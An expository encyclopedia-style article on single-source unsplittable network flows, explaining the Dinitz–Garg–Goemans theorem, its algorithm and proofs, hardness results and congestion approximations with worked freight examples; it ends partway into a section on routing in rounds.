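# The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on unsplittable network flows

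## What is an unsplittable flow, and why is it hard to find one?

The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture is a disproved statement in combinatorial optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best of finitely many arrangements. It concerns networks in which one source supplies many destinations and every delivery must travel whole, along a single route. Such a routing is called an unsplittable flow. Planners usually start with a plan that lets deliveries split, which is easier to find, and then change it so that none do. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* (1999) that this can always be done without adding more than the size of the largest delivery to the load on any link. Goemans conjectured that the same limit can always be met without raising the total cost. The conjecture stayed open until July 2026, when Dmitry Rybin announced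 a counterexample with seven vertices. Ge, Xie and colleagues recount in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (2026) that ChatGPT produced it over four prompts.

There are practical reasons to keep a delivery whole. Splitting an optical signal over several paths takes special equipment, and a haulier often cannot sensibly divide a load between routes, as Debgupta, Morell and Skutella note in *Unsplittable Transshipments* (2026).

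### A depot, two hubs and two customers

Suppose a depot $s$ has to deliver 6 tonnes to a customer $t_1$ and 4 tonnes to a customer $t_2$. Lorries can go through either of two hubs, $h_1$ or $h_2$, and each hub has a road to each customer. Each road from the depot to a hub can carry 5 tonnes a day, while the roads beyond the hubs have no limit. Moving a tonne from the depot costs 1 to $h_1$ and 2 to $h_2$, and travel beyond the hubs is free.

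Formally, the places are the vertices of a directed network and the one-way roads are its arcs. The depot is the source, the customers are terminals, and the amount $d(t)$ that terminal $t$ must receive is its demand. Each arc $a$ has a capacity $u(a)$, the most it may carry, and a cost $c(a) \ge 0$ per unit carried. The largest demand, $d_{\max}$, is 6 tonnes here.

If the customers accept partial loads, the depot can send half of each order through each hub. Each hub road then carries 3 + 2 = 5 tonnes, exactly its capacity, and the day's bill is 5·1 + 5·2 = 15. If every order has to stay whole, only four plans remain:

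| Route of the 6 tonnes | Route of the 4 tonnes | Load on $(s,h_1)$ | Load on $(s,h_2)$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| via $h_1$ | via $h_1$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| via $h_1$ | via $h_2$ | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| via $h_2$ | via $h_1$ | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| via $h_2$ | via $h_2$ | 0 | 10 | 20 |

None of the four fits. Each puts at least 6 tonnes on a road built for 5.

### The two kinds of flow

A fractional flow $x$ gives every arc a load $x(a) \ge 0$ in such a way that goods neither vanish nor appear along the route. With one terminal per vertex, this condition, called flow conservation, reads

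$$\sum_{a \text{ leaving } v} x(a) \;-\; \sum_{a \text{ entering } v} x(a) \;=\; \begin{cases} \sum_t d(t) & \text{if } v = s,\\ -d(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is a terminal},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A fractional flow may split demands but doesn't have to. If several terminals share a vertex, we can move each to a new vertex, connected to the shared one by its own arc, and the formula then applies.

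The formula has only one number per arc and doesn't record whose goods the arc carries, but these numbers are enough to work out how to supply each terminal. Cho and Wein explain why in *Unsplittable Flows*, an MIT course project, using a shipment of apples, bananas and oranges. We can break the flow into paths and cycles, discard the cycles, and assign the paths, or fractions of paths, to one terminal after another until each has its full demand.

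An unsplittable flow $y$ starts from the paths instead. For each terminal $t$ one chooses a single path $P_t$ from $s$ to $t$, and the whole demand $d(t)$ follows it. The load on an arc is the sum of the demands whose path uses it:

$$y(a) = \sum_{t \,:\, a \in P_t} d(t).$$

The cost of the flow is the sum over all arcs of unit cost times load, and one can equally well add it up path by path:

$$\sum_{a} c(a)\,y(a) \;=\; \sum_t d(t)\,c(P_t), \qquad \text{where } c(P_t) = \sum_{a \in P_t} c(a).$$

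For the second plan in the table, both sums give 6·1 + 4·2 = 14. The cost of a fractional flow is likewise $\sum_a c(a)x(a)$.

### Why splitting makes the problem easy

Flow conservation is a set of linear equations in the loads $x(a)$, the capacity limits are linear inequalities, and the cost is a linear function. Finding a fractional flow of minimum cost is therefore a linear program. Computers routinely solve linear programs at large scale, and this one, called minimum-cost flow, has faster methods of its own. In 2022 a group including Rasmus Kyng and Maximilian Probst Gutenberg found an algorithm whose running time grows almost linearly with the number of arcs $m$, but it was too intricate to program as it stood. Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*, built a simplified version and measured running times that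 grew like $m^{1.04}$ on one family of grid networks, against $m^{1.48}$ for the standard solvers. The standard solvers still have smaller constant factors, but researchers don't regard the fractional problem as a bottleneck.

There is also an exact criterion for when a fractional flow within the capacities exists. Draw a line around any set $S$ of vertices that leaves out the source. Everything the terminals inside $S$ need has to cross that line inwards, so the arcs entering $S$ must have enough capacity between them:

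$$\sum_{a \text{ entering } S} u(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{t \in S} d(t) \qquad \text{for every } S \text{ with } s \notin S.$$

This condition, called the cut condition, is clearly necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, add a vertex $T$ to the network and an arc from each terminal $t$ to $T$ with capacity $d(t)$. A fractional flow that meets all demands exists exactly when a flow can send the total demand from $s$ to $T$. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow from $s$ to $T$ equals the minimum capacity of a cut between them. If a cut puts the vertices of $S$ on the side of $T$, it consists of the arcs entering $S$ and the new arcs from terminals outside $S$. Their total capacity is at least the total demand exactly when the arcs entering $S$ can carry the demand inside $S$, which is the cut condition. The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added vertex, but a single maximum-flow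 computation checks them all.

The freight example satisfies the cut condition, since the two hub roads have a total capacity of 10 tonnes and the customers need exactly 10. Yet no unsplittable flow fits within the capacities. For single-path routing, the cut condition is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient, and nobody knows an efficiently checkable condition to replace it.

### Why single paths make it hard

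There is good reason to think that no such condition exists. Deciding whether an unsplittable flow fits within given capacities is NP-hard. This means that a method that settled every case in time bounded by a power of the input's length would give similarly fast methods for a huge class of problems, and for many of these, decades of attempts have produced no such method. The proof can start from Partition, which is already known to be NP-hard, and restate it as a flow problem. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a given list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

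A small network has a source and one other vertex, with two parallel arcs from the source to that vertex, each of capacity 15. The demands at the second vertex are 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and each must use just one arc. The demands total 30, which is also the combined capacity, so a routing fits only if it fills both arcs exactly. Such a routing divides the demands into two groups with equal sums, and any such division gives a routing that fits. Here, one arc can carry 9 + 6 and the other 8 + 4 + 3.

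If we replace the 6 and the 4 with two 5s, the total is still 30 and the cut condition still holds. The fractional problem is still trivial, because we can send half of everything along each arc. But there is no unsplittable flow, because the arc that takes the 9 needs exactly 6 more, and no selection from 8, 5, 5 and 3 adds up to 6. We can check this by inspection with five numbers, but a list of fifty has $2^{49}$ divisions, more than 500 trillion. Any general method for unsplittable flows would have to handle all such lists, even on a network of only two vertices.

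A simple table-filling method solves Partition quickly when the numbers are small, but unsplittable flow remains hard even then. Dinitz and colleagues observe that it also includes 3-Partition, which stays NP-complete when all the numbers are small. The task in 3-Partition is to sort $3m$ numbers, each strictly between a quarter and a half of a target $T$ and with total $mT$, into $m$ triples that each add up to $T$. In the flow version, each number is a demand to be routed on one of $m$ parallel arcs of capacity $T$. Since the demands total $mT$, every arc must be full, and the sizes force exactly three demands onto each.

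When arcs have costs, finding the cheapest unsplittable flow includes another classic problem, Knapsack, in which one packs the most valuable selection of items into a bag of limited size. Skutella (2002), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, turns each item into a terminal whose demand is the item's size. Each terminal has two routes: a free one through a shared arc whose capacity is the size of the bag, and a private arc whose cost per unit of flow is the item's value divided by its size. Sending an item by its private arc costs its value, so the cheapest unsplittable flow leaves the least possible value outside the bag.

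The difficulty in all these cases comes from demands of different sizes. If all demands equal 1 and all capacities are whole numbers, a classical result guarantees a minimum-cost fractional flow whose loads are also whole numbers. Skutella states this result for any common unit. We can decompose such a flow into paths that carry one unit each, with one path for each terminal. With demands of 6 and 4, whole-number loads are not enough. The freight example has loads of 5 and 5, but the flow still splits both orders.

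### Kleinberg's questions

Jon Kleinberg posed the single-source problem in the conference paper *Single-source unsplittable flow* (1996), when Goemans was supervising his doctoral thesis, *Approximation algorithms for disjoint paths problems* (1996). Kleinberg started from the easy case just described, deciding whether there are paths from a source to each of several terminals such that no two paths share an arc. Menger's theorem, a result on connectivity that underlies the max-flow min-cut theorem, answers this completely. Kleinberg then let each terminal have its own demand of at most 1 and each arc its own capacity of at least 1, so that any single demand fits through any arc but several together may not.

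Kleinberg's paper treats the yes-or-no question and three optimization problems that arise when the answer is no. The demands 9, 8, 5, 5 and 3 on two arcs of capacity 15 illustrate all four. Feasibility is whether all demands fit, and here they do not. Congestion is the smallest factor $\alpha \ge 1$ by which one must multiply all capacities to make the demands fit. The most even division is 16 against 14, so $\alpha$ is 16/15, or about 1.07. The number of rounds is the fewest separate shipments, each within the capacities, that serve every demand. Two are enough here, for instance 9 + 5 and 8 + 5 in the first round and 3 in the second. The maximum routable demand is the most that one can deliver in a single round, here 27 of the 30 units.

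All three optimization problems are also NP-hard, so Kleinberg developed algorithms that come within a constant factor of the best answer. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans later improved all three factors with a single theorem about individual arcs. The theorem requires two simplifications of the set-up.

### Doing without capacities and cycles

Capacities can go first. Suppose one knows how to turn any fractional flow $x$ into an unsplittable flow $y$ with $y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max}$ on every arc. Given a network with capacities, compute a fractional flow that respects them and convert it. Then

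$$y(a) \;\le\; x(a) + d_{\max} \;\le\; u(a) + d_{\max},$$

so the same bound holds against the capacities. Swamy, Traub and colleagues, who spell this out in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (2025), add that if no fractional flow respects the capacities, no unsplittable flow does either. The hardest case is the one in which the fractional flow already fills every arc, $u(a) = x(a)$. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023), in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, accordingly measure every violation against $x$ itself.

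The overload on an arc $a$ is $y(a) - x(a)$. An unsplittable flow is admissible if its overload is at most $d_{\max}$ on every arc, and cost-preserving if it costs no more than the fractional flow it replaces. In the freight example, all four plans are admissible because the largest overload is 10 − 5 = 5 tonnes and the largest demand, $d_{\max}$, is 6. Only the plans that cost 10 and 14 are also cost-preserving, because the split plan costs 15.

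We can also remove directed cycles. Suppose $x$ sends a positive load along every arc of a directed cycle. We subtract the smallest of these loads from every arc of the cycle. Each vertex on the cycle loses as much inflow as outflow, so the flow still meets all demands, and at least one arc drops to zero. We delete all arcs with zero load and repeat until no directed cycles remain. The result is a fractional flow $x'$ on an acyclic network, with $x'(a) \le x(a)$ on every arc. Because costs are nonnegative, $x'$ costs no more than $x$. Any unsplittable flow that is admissible and cost-preserving for $x'$ is therefore admissible and cost-preserving for $x$. To prove that such flows always exist, it is thus enough to consider acyclic networks.

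The argument works only if the load has upper limits and no lower limits. For example, flow conservation allows a fractional flow to send 100 tonnes around a cycle between two towns, even in a network whose demands total 10 tonnes. But a path visits no vertex twice, so an unsplittable flow puts at most 10 tonnes on any arc, and each of the two arcs between the towns must lose at least 90 tonnes. Some later variants also limit how much load an arc may lose, so they must assume that the network is acyclic.

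## How much overload does single-path routing need?

By the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, for every fractional flow $x$ there is an unsplittable flow $y$ that serves the same demands and satisfies

$$y(a) < x(a) + d_{\max} \qquad \text{for every arc } a.$$

The theorem gives slightly more than admissibility, because it keeps the overload strictly below $d_{\max}$, while an admissible flow may have an overload of exactly $d_{\max}$. The difference matters when all quantities are whole numbers. Suppose every demand is 1, every capacity $u(a)$ is a whole number, and $x$ respects the capacities. Then $y(a) < u(a) + 1$, and since $y(a)$ is a whole number, $y(a) \le u(a)$. The theorem therefore includes the classical result on unit demands, apart from costs, which it would not do if its bound were "at most" instead of "less than".

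Dinitz and colleagues also state a sharper form. On every arc that $y$ uses, one can leave out a single demand so that the remaining ones sum to less than $x(a)$. The demand to leave out may as well be the largest on that arc, which gives

$$y(a) - x(a) \;<\; \max_{t \,:\, a \in P_t} d(t).$$

The overload on an arc is thus less than the largest demand that uses it. If the biggest order in a freight network is 6 tonnes but a road carries only half-tonne parcels, the overload on that road is below half a tonne. It also follows that an arc whose fractional load is no larger than the smallest demand carries at most one demand.

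Scheduling theory already had a bound of this form. Suppose each job can run on some of the available machines and takes equally long on each of them. If a schedule that may divide jobs between machines finishes by time $T$, then some schedule that keeps every job whole finishes by $T$ plus the length of the longest job. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos proved this, and Shmoys and Tardos later gave a different proof. The freight example has the same form, with hubs as machines and customers as jobs. Dinitz and colleagues extended the bound from these two-layer networks to all networks, using a method that differs from both earlier ones even on the scheduling problem.

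### Moving terminals back to the source

The proof is an algorithm that starts from a fractional flow $x$ without directed cycles and keeps a current flow $f$, which at first equals $x$. It moves the terminals backwards along the arcs until all of them reach the source.

Moving a terminal $t$ from $v$ back to $u$ along the arc $(u,v)$ means that its demand will reach $v$ by that arc. The algorithm subtracts $d(t)$ from $f(u,v)$, treats $t$ as a terminal at $u$, and deletes the arc if its flow has dropped to zero. Once every terminal is at the source, the path $P_t$ consists of the arcs that $t$ moved along, in reverse order. The load $y(a)$ is the sum of the demands of the terminals that moved along $a$.

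A terminal can cross an arc only if the arc carries at least that terminal's demand. When no terminal can move, the algorithm shifts flow from some arcs to others until one carries enough for a terminal to cross. Only these shifts can cause overload, and most of the algorithm's rules exist to limit it.

Two parallel arcs from $s$ to $v$ illustrate both operations. Each arc carries 2.5, and two terminals at $v$ have demands 3 and 2. The algorithm can immediately move the terminal with demand 2 along the upper arc, which leaves 0.5 there. It can't yet move the terminal with demand 3, because the arcs now carry only 0.5 and 2.5. It therefore shifts 0.5 from the upper arc to the lower one. The total arriving at $v$ stays the same, but the lower arc now carries 3, so the remaining terminal can move along it. The final loads are 2 on the upper arc and 3 on the lower.

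The shift could also have gone the other way, moving all 2.5 units from the lower arc to the upper one, which already carried 0.5. The demand of 3 would then have used the upper arc, as the demand of 2 did, for final loads of 5 and 0. These loads are less even, but the overload of 2.5 is still below the largest demand, 3. The algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two shifts, and it ignores costs.

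### The rules in full

Dinitz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with a source $s$ and three other vertices, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The source sends 8 units to $u$ and 3 to $v$. From $u$, 6 units go on to $v$ and 2 to $w$, and $v$ sends another 2 to $w$. A terminal at $v$ has demand 7, and one at $w$ has demand 4.

**Preliminary moves.** The algorithm first moves every terminal back as far as possible along arcs whose flow is at least the terminal's demand. In the two-arc network, this step moved the demand of 2. In the four-vertex network no terminal moves, because the arcs entering the terminal with demand 7 carry 3 and 6, and the two arcs entering the terminal with demand 4 carry 2 each. A terminal is *regular* if every arc entering its vertex carries less than its demand, and *irregular* otherwise. After the preliminary moves, all terminals that have not reached the source are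 regular, but irregular ones can appear later.

The rest of the algorithm runs in iterations, each of which begins by labelling arcs. An arc $(u,v)$ is *singular* if $v$ and every vertex reachable from $v$ have at most one outgoing arc each. A singular arc is therefore followed by a single path to a dead end. In the four-vertex network, $(s,u)$ is not singular because $u$ has two outgoing arcs, but every other arc is.

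The algorithm next looks for an alternating cycle around which to shift flow. It starts at any vertex, for example the source, and follows outgoing arcs for as long as it can. Since the network is acyclic, this forward path must end at a vertex without outgoing arcs, which Debgupta and colleagues call a junction. The search then goes backwards from the junction along an incoming arc other than the one it arrived on. It continues backwards until it reaches a vertex with a second outgoing arc, and follows that arc forwards. It keeps alternating until it returns to a vertex it has already visited, then drops the part of the route before its first visit there.

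Every arc the search follows backwards is singular. The junction has no outgoing arcs, so every arc entering it is singular, and the search continues backwards only through vertices whose only outgoing arc is the one it just followed.

If the search in the four-vertex network starts at $u$, it can go forward to $w$, which is a junction. It then goes back along $(v,w)$ to $v$. Because $v$ has no other outgoing arc, the search continues back along $(s,v)$ to $s$, then goes forward along $(s,u)$ to $u$, which closes the cycle.

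The algorithm subtracts an amount $\varepsilon$ from the flow on each forward arc of the cycle and adds $\varepsilon$ to the flow on each backward arc. This keeps every vertex in balance. At a junction, one incoming arc loses $\varepsilon$ and another gains it. Where the cycle turns from backward to forward, one outgoing arc loses $\varepsilon$ and another gains it. At all other vertices on the cycle, inflow and outflow change by the same amount.

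Two limits determine $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon_1 = \min_{a \text{ forward}} f(a), \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \min\{\, d(t) - f(a) \;:\; a \text{ backward},\ t \text{ at the head of } a,\ d(t) > f(a) \,\}.$$

The algorithm shifts the smaller of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. If this is $\varepsilon_1$, the shift empties a forward arc, which then disappears. If it is $\varepsilon_2$, some backward arc now carries exactly the demand of a terminal at the vertex the arc points to. In the four-vertex network, $\varepsilon_1$ is the smaller of 2 and 8, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the smaller of 4 − 2 and 7 − 3, so both limits equal 2.

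A terminal $t$ may now move back across an arc entering its vertex if the arc is singular and carries exactly $d(t)$, or is not singular and carries at least $d(t)$. If both kinds of arc are available, it takes the singular one. The algorithm repeats this until no terminal can move, so one terminal may cross several arcs in the same iteration. Cho and Wein point out that arcs keep their labels from the start of the iteration, even if deletions make more of them singular.

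In the four-vertex network, the shift of 2 empties $(u,w)$ and raises the flow on $(v,w)$ to 4. The terminal with demand 4 then moves across $(v,w)$ to $v$, and the arc disappears. The arcs entering $v$ now carry 5 and 6. Either flow is large enough for a demand of 4, but both arcs are singular and neither carries exactly 4, so the terminal has to stay at $v$ and is irregular.

In the next iteration, the cycle runs forward from $u$ to $v$, back to $s$, and forward to $u$, with $\varepsilon_1 = 6$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 7 - 5 = 2$. Shifting 2 units leaves 7 units on $(s,v)$ and 4 on each of $(u,v)$ and $(s,u)$. The demand of 7 moves to the source. The demand of 4 crosses $(u,v)$ and then $(s,u)$, which had become singular when $u$ lost its arc to $w$, so both terminals are now at the source.

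| Arc | Fractional load $x$ | Flow after the first shift | Flow after the second shift | Final load $y$ | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,u)$ | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| $(s,v)$ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| $(u,v)$ | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| $(u,w)$ | 2 | 0 | deleted | 0 | −2 |
| $(v,w)$ | 2 | 4 | deleted | 4 | 2 |

The demand of 7 goes directly from $s$ to $v$, and the demand of 4 goes through $u$ and $v$ to $w$. The largest overload is 4, and the theorem allows any overload below 7.

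### Why the overload stays below the largest demand

To prove the bound, consider a single arc $a$ and let $D$ be the sum of the demands that have crossed it so far. Shifts add flow only to backward arcs, and these are singular. Until $a$ becomes singular, its flow can therefore only fall, and each terminal that crosses takes its demand out of the original load $x(a)$. This gives

$$D + f(a) \le x(a).$$

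While the arc exists, $f(a)$ is positive, so $D < x(a)$. The same count includes the preliminary moves, because no shift has happened yet.

Once $a$ is singular, it stays singular until the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm never adds arcs, so no vertex can gain an outgoing arc. Shifts may now raise the flow on $a$, possibly far above $x(a)$. But a terminal can cross $a$ only when the flow equals its demand exactly, and then the arc is empty and disappears. At most one terminal can therefore cross after $a$ becomes singular, and

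$$y(a) \;\le\; D + d_{\max} \;<\; x(a) + d_{\max}.$$

If no terminal crosses $a$ while it is singular, the final load is at most $x(a)$, so there is no overload. The same count gives the sharper form. If a terminal does cross $a$ while it is singular, the other demands on $a$ sum to $D$, which is less than $x(a)$. If none does, all the demands on $a$ sum to at most $x(a)$, so leaving out any one of them makes the sum less than $x(a)$.

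The four-vertex network also shows why the algorithm held back the demand of 4 at $v$, although $(s,v)$ carried 5. Suppose that demand had crossed, leaving 1 unit of flow on the arc. The next shift could have raised the flow to 7, and the demand of 7 would have crossed too. The arc would have ended with a load of 11, exceeding its fractional flow of 3 by 8, which is more than the largest demand.

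### Why the algorithm never gets stuck

The argument so far assumes that the search always finds an alternating cycle. The search could fail at a junction with only one incoming arc, because it would have no other arc to leave by.

Regular terminals rule this out. Each arc entering a regular terminal's vertex carries less than that terminal's demand, but the total inflow is at least that demand, so the vertex must have at least two incoming arcs. A vertex with only an irregular terminal might have just one incoming arc, so Dinitz and colleagues prove that an irregular terminal always shares its vertex with a regular one.

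Suppose $t$ is an irregular terminal at $v$ at the start of an iteration. Some arc $e$ entering $v$ carries more than $d(t)$, since $t would already have crossed an arc carrying exactly $d(t)$. The flow on $e$ cannot have risen past $d(t)$ while $t$ was at $v$, because the limit $\varepsilon_2$ would have stopped the shift at exactly $d(t)$, and then $t$, or another terminal with the same demand, would have crossed $e$ and removed it. So $t$ must have arrived at $v$ from some vertex $w$ when $e$ already carried more than $d(t)$.

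It did not continue across $e$, so $e$ was singular. By definition, $v$ then had at most one outgoing arc, $(v,w)$, which was also singular. That arc disappeared when $t$ crossed it. Since then $v$ has had no outgoing arcs, so no further terminal can have arrived there, and $t$ is the only irregular terminal at $v$. More than $d(t)$ still flows into $v$ and nothing flows out, so at least one other terminal must be at $v$ to absorb the rest, and it must be regular.

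Every junction holds at least one terminal, because flow arrives and none leaves. It therefore has a second incoming arc, where the backward path can begin. This path always reaches a vertex with a second outgoing arc, where the search can turn forwards. This is because the flow on the arc by which the search first reached the junction also comes from the source, along a different route. That route must branch off from the backward path somewhere, at the source if nowhere else, and the vertex where it branches has a second outgoing arc.

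### Running time

Let $n$ be the number of vertices, $m$ the number of arcs and $k$ the number of terminals. Each iteration removes at least one arc. Either the shift empties a forward arc, or it raises the flow on a backward arc to exactly the demand of a terminal, and moving that terminal across the arc empties it. So there are at most $m$ iterations.

Finding a cycle takes time proportional to $n$, because the search stops as soon as it repeats a vertex. Computing $\varepsilon_2$ takes time proportional to $k$. Each terminal makes at most $n$ moves in total, since it cannot return to a vertex in an acyclic network, and updating the singular labels takes total time proportional to $m$. The running time is $O(nm + km)$, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. Dinitz and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the terminals at each vertex in binary heaps, a data structure for sorted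 retrieval. This version runs in time $O(nm + kn \log k)$, which is better when the network has many more arcs than vertices.

The algorithm also works for undirected networks, in which traffic may use each link in either direction. One replaces each link with two opposite arcs, computes a fractional flow and removes its directed cycles. Two opposite arcs that both carry flow form such a cycle, so each link now carries flow in at most one direction. The algorithm then runs as before. It never sends a demand along an arc with no fractional flow, so no link carries traffic in both directions, and the same bound holds.

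### A proof from the opposite direction

Morell and Skutella (2021), in *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds*, proved the bound in about a page. Their proof starts with any unsplittable flow, however badly it overloads the arcs, and reroutes demands until the flow meets the bound. The 1999 algorithm instead starts with a fractional flow and limits the overload while removing the splits.

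Given $x$ and a current unsplittable flow $y$, a vertex $v$ is *open* if some path $Q$ from $s$ to $v$ has $y(a) \le x(a)$ on every arc $a$. If a terminal's path passes through an open vertex $v$, we can replace the part before $v$ with $Q$. Each arc $a$ of $Q$ carried at most $x(a)$ and gains at most one demand, so its load is now at most $x(a) + d_{\max}$.

In the four-vertex network, suppose both demands start on the direct arc from $s$ to $v$. Its load of 11 exceeds the limit of 3 + 7 = 10. The route through $u$ is empty, so $v$ is open and we can move the demand of 7 to that route. The arcs $(s,u)$ and $(u,v)$ now carry 7 each, against fractional loads of 8 and 6. The only path to $w$ without overloaded arcs now goes from $s$ to $u$ to $w$, so we move the demand of 4 there. The final loads are 11 on $(s,u)$, 7 on $(u,v)$ and 4 on $(u,w)$, with overloads of 3, 1 and 2. This admissible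 flow differs from the one in the table.

The general procedure handles the terminals one at a time, rerouting demands until the next terminal's vertex is open and then giving that terminal an entirely new path. From then on, all arcs on that path stay within the bound, because a rerouting adds load only to arcs that were not overloaded. After the last terminal, the bound holds on every arc. The bound also holds in the version that leaves out one demand, but this proof gives "at most $x(a)$" instead of the 1999 algorithm's "less than $x(a)$".

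We still have to show that, for any given vertex, some sequence of reroutings can open it. Suppose this fails for some unsplittable flow $y$, and let $X$ be the set of vertices that reroutings starting from $y$ can open. The source belongs to $X$. Rerouting $y$ can shrink $X$ but never enlarge it, so we can choose $y$ such that $X$ is as small as possible, and further reroutings then leave $X$ unchanged.

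Then every arc leaving $X$ is overloaded. Suppose instead that some arc from $v$ in $X$ to $w$ outside $X$ has load at most its fractional load. The shortest sequence of reroutings that opens $v$ uses only paths through open vertices, so it cannot add load to this arc before $v$ is open. Once $v$ is open, $w$ is open too, which contradicts the choice of $w$.

So $y$ sends more flow out of $X$ than $x$ does. Both flows deliver the same total demand outside $X$, so the outflow from $X$ minus the inflow is the same for both. Hence $y$ sends some flow back into $X$. Rerouting cannot increase this inflow, because the new paths stay inside $X$. Since there are only finitely many unsplittable flows, we can choose $y$ to minimize this inflow.

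Take an arc that enters $X$ at a vertex $v$ and carries some demand. Reroutings can open $v$, and the demand stays on the arc because the inflow was already minimal. We can then reroute this demand to $v$ along a path inside $X$, which reduces the inflow below its minimum, a contradiction.

This proof does not need the notions of singular arcs or irregular terminals. But the fact that there are finitely many flows does not by itself give a practical bound on the number of reroutings, whereas the 1999 algorithm finishes after at most $m$ iterations.

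### The bound cannot be lowered

No fixed fraction of $d_{\max}$ below 1, such as $0.9\,d_{\max}$, can bound the overload in all networks. Suppose there is one terminal with demand 1, and a fractional flow divides this demand equally among $q$ parallel arcs, so that each carries $1/q$. An unsplittable flow must put the whole demand on one arc, which overloads it by $1 - 1/q$. As $q$ grows, this overload approaches $d_{\max} = 1$.

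The arcs in that example would be too small for the demand if their capacities were $1/q$. Dinitz and colleagues therefore constructed an instance in which every arc has capacity 1 and no demand exceeds 1, so each demand on its own fits through any arc. The source has arcs to $q$ vertices. Each of these vertices has a terminal with demand $1 - 1/q$ and an arc to the same further vertex, which has a terminal with demand 1. In the fractional flow, each arc from the source carries 1 unit. Of this, $1 - 1/q$ stays at the first vertex and $1/q$ continues to the last terminal, which receives $q \cdot 1/q = 1$ in total.

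Each smaller demand has only one possible path. The demand of 1 has to share one of these paths, and the arc from the source then carries $2 - 1/q$. The load is 1.75 for $q = 4$ and 1.99 for $q = 100$. Even when every demand fits through every arc, switching to single paths can nearly double the load on an already full arc.

Dinitz and colleagues note that the example needs only one large demand, of size 1, because one can divide each smaller demand into tiny ones with separate terminals at the same vertex. Skutella divides demands in the same way to show that the bound remains tight when every demand is a multiple of every smaller one. For $q = 4$, we can replace each demand of 0.75 by three demands of 0.25. All demands and fractional loads are then multiples of 0.25, so an overload below 1 can be at most 0.75, which this instance reaches.

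The theorem can be strengthened slightly, though not by lowering the bound. Leonid Zosin proved that one may raise the demand of any single terminal to $d_{\max}$, without changing $x$, and there will still be an unsplittable flow with $y(a) < x(a) + d_{\max}$ on every arc. In the freight example, we can raise the order of 4 tonnes to 6. The fractional load on each hub road is still 5, so the new load has to stay below 11 tonnes. Sending both orders through the same hub would now put 12 tonnes on a road, so Zosin's version guarantees a plan that uses different hubs, while the original theorem also allows both orders to go through the same one.

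## What else did the theorem make possible?

Dinitz and colleagues applied the theorem to Kleinberg's three optimization problems: congestion, the number of rounds and the maximum routable demand. Most of their results assume that every arc can carry any single demand, so $d_{\max} \le u_{\min}$, where $u_{\min}$ is the smallest capacity in the network. Researchers call this the no-bottleneck assumption. The freight example violates it, because its hub roads carry 5 tonnes and the larger order is 6 tonnes.

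Without this assumption, an overload of $d_{\max}$ can be many times an arc's capacity, and good solutions become much harder to find. *The Inapproximability of Maximum Single-Sink Unsplittable, Priority and Confluent Flow Problems* (2015) cites a theorem of Azar and Regev about serving as many terminals as possible in one round on a directed network with $m$ arcs. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to serve a number of terminals within a factor of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the maximum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

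### Congestion

If the cut condition holds, some fractional flow respects the capacities. The theorem turns it into an unsplittable flow with

$$y(a) \;<\; u(a) + d_{\max} \;\le\; u(a) + u_{\min} \;\le\; 2u(a),$$

so doubling the capacities is always enough. No smaller constant would do, since the instance with unit capacities described earlier forces a congestion of $2 - 1/q$.

If the cut condition fails, let $\alpha$ be the smallest factor by which one can multiply all capacities to make it hold. A binary search finds $\alpha$, using one maximum-flow computation per step. No unsplittable flow can have congestion below $\alpha$, because it would also be a fractional flow within the same enlarged capacities. Applying the theorem to a fractional flow within the capacities $\alpha u(a)$ gives

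$$y(a) \;<\; \alpha u(a) + d_{\max} \;\le\; (\alpha + 1)\,u(a) \;\le\; 2\alpha u(a).$$

The result is a 2-approximation, with congestion at most twice the lowest possible. Suppose three demands of 10 must be routed over two parallel arcs of capacity 10. Then $\alpha$ is 1.5, and the theorem guarantees a routing with both loads below 25. Sending all three demands over one arc would give it a load of 30, so the routing must have loads of 20 and 10, which is the best possible.

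Kleinberg's algorithm had guaranteed a factor of 16. Stavros Kolliopoulos and Cliff Stein reduced this to 3.23 in 1997, and Skutella credits a later version of their work with a factor of 3.

Dinitz and colleagues also give a 5-approximation that works without the no-bottleneck assumption, improving on Kolliopoulos and Stein's 5.83. The algorithm scales the capacities just enough to allow a fractional flow in which each demand uses only arcs with scaled capacity at least as large as the demand. It then groups the demands into size classes, such as 4 to 8 and 2 to 4, and converts each class separately into an unsplittable flow. If an arc has scaled capacity $u$, every class that uses it contains only demands below $2u$. The overloads from successive classes are therefore less than $2u$, $u$, $u/2$ and so on, for a total of less than $4u$. The fractional load is at most $u$, so the arc's total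 load is below $5u$.

An algorithm could still guarantee a factor below 2 if its result is compared with the best unsplittable flow instead of the fractional one. But the work of Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos on scheduling implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP. Skutella raised this limit to $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$ for networks where some arcs have less capacity than the largest demand. His proof encodes a logical formula in a network with one demand of 1 and several of $\delta$, on arcs of capacity 1 or $\delta$. If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, all the demands can be routed within the capacities. If not, either the demand of 1 has to use an arc of capacity $\delta$, for a congestion of $1/\delta$, or it has to share an arc of capacity 1 with a smaller demand, for a congestion of $1 + \delta$. When $\delta \approx 0.618$, the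 congestion is about 1.618 in both cases.

### Five rounds by copying the network

When the cut condition holds, five rounds are enough to serve every terminal without overloading any arc. The proof makes one copy of the network for each round and applies the theorem to all the copies together.

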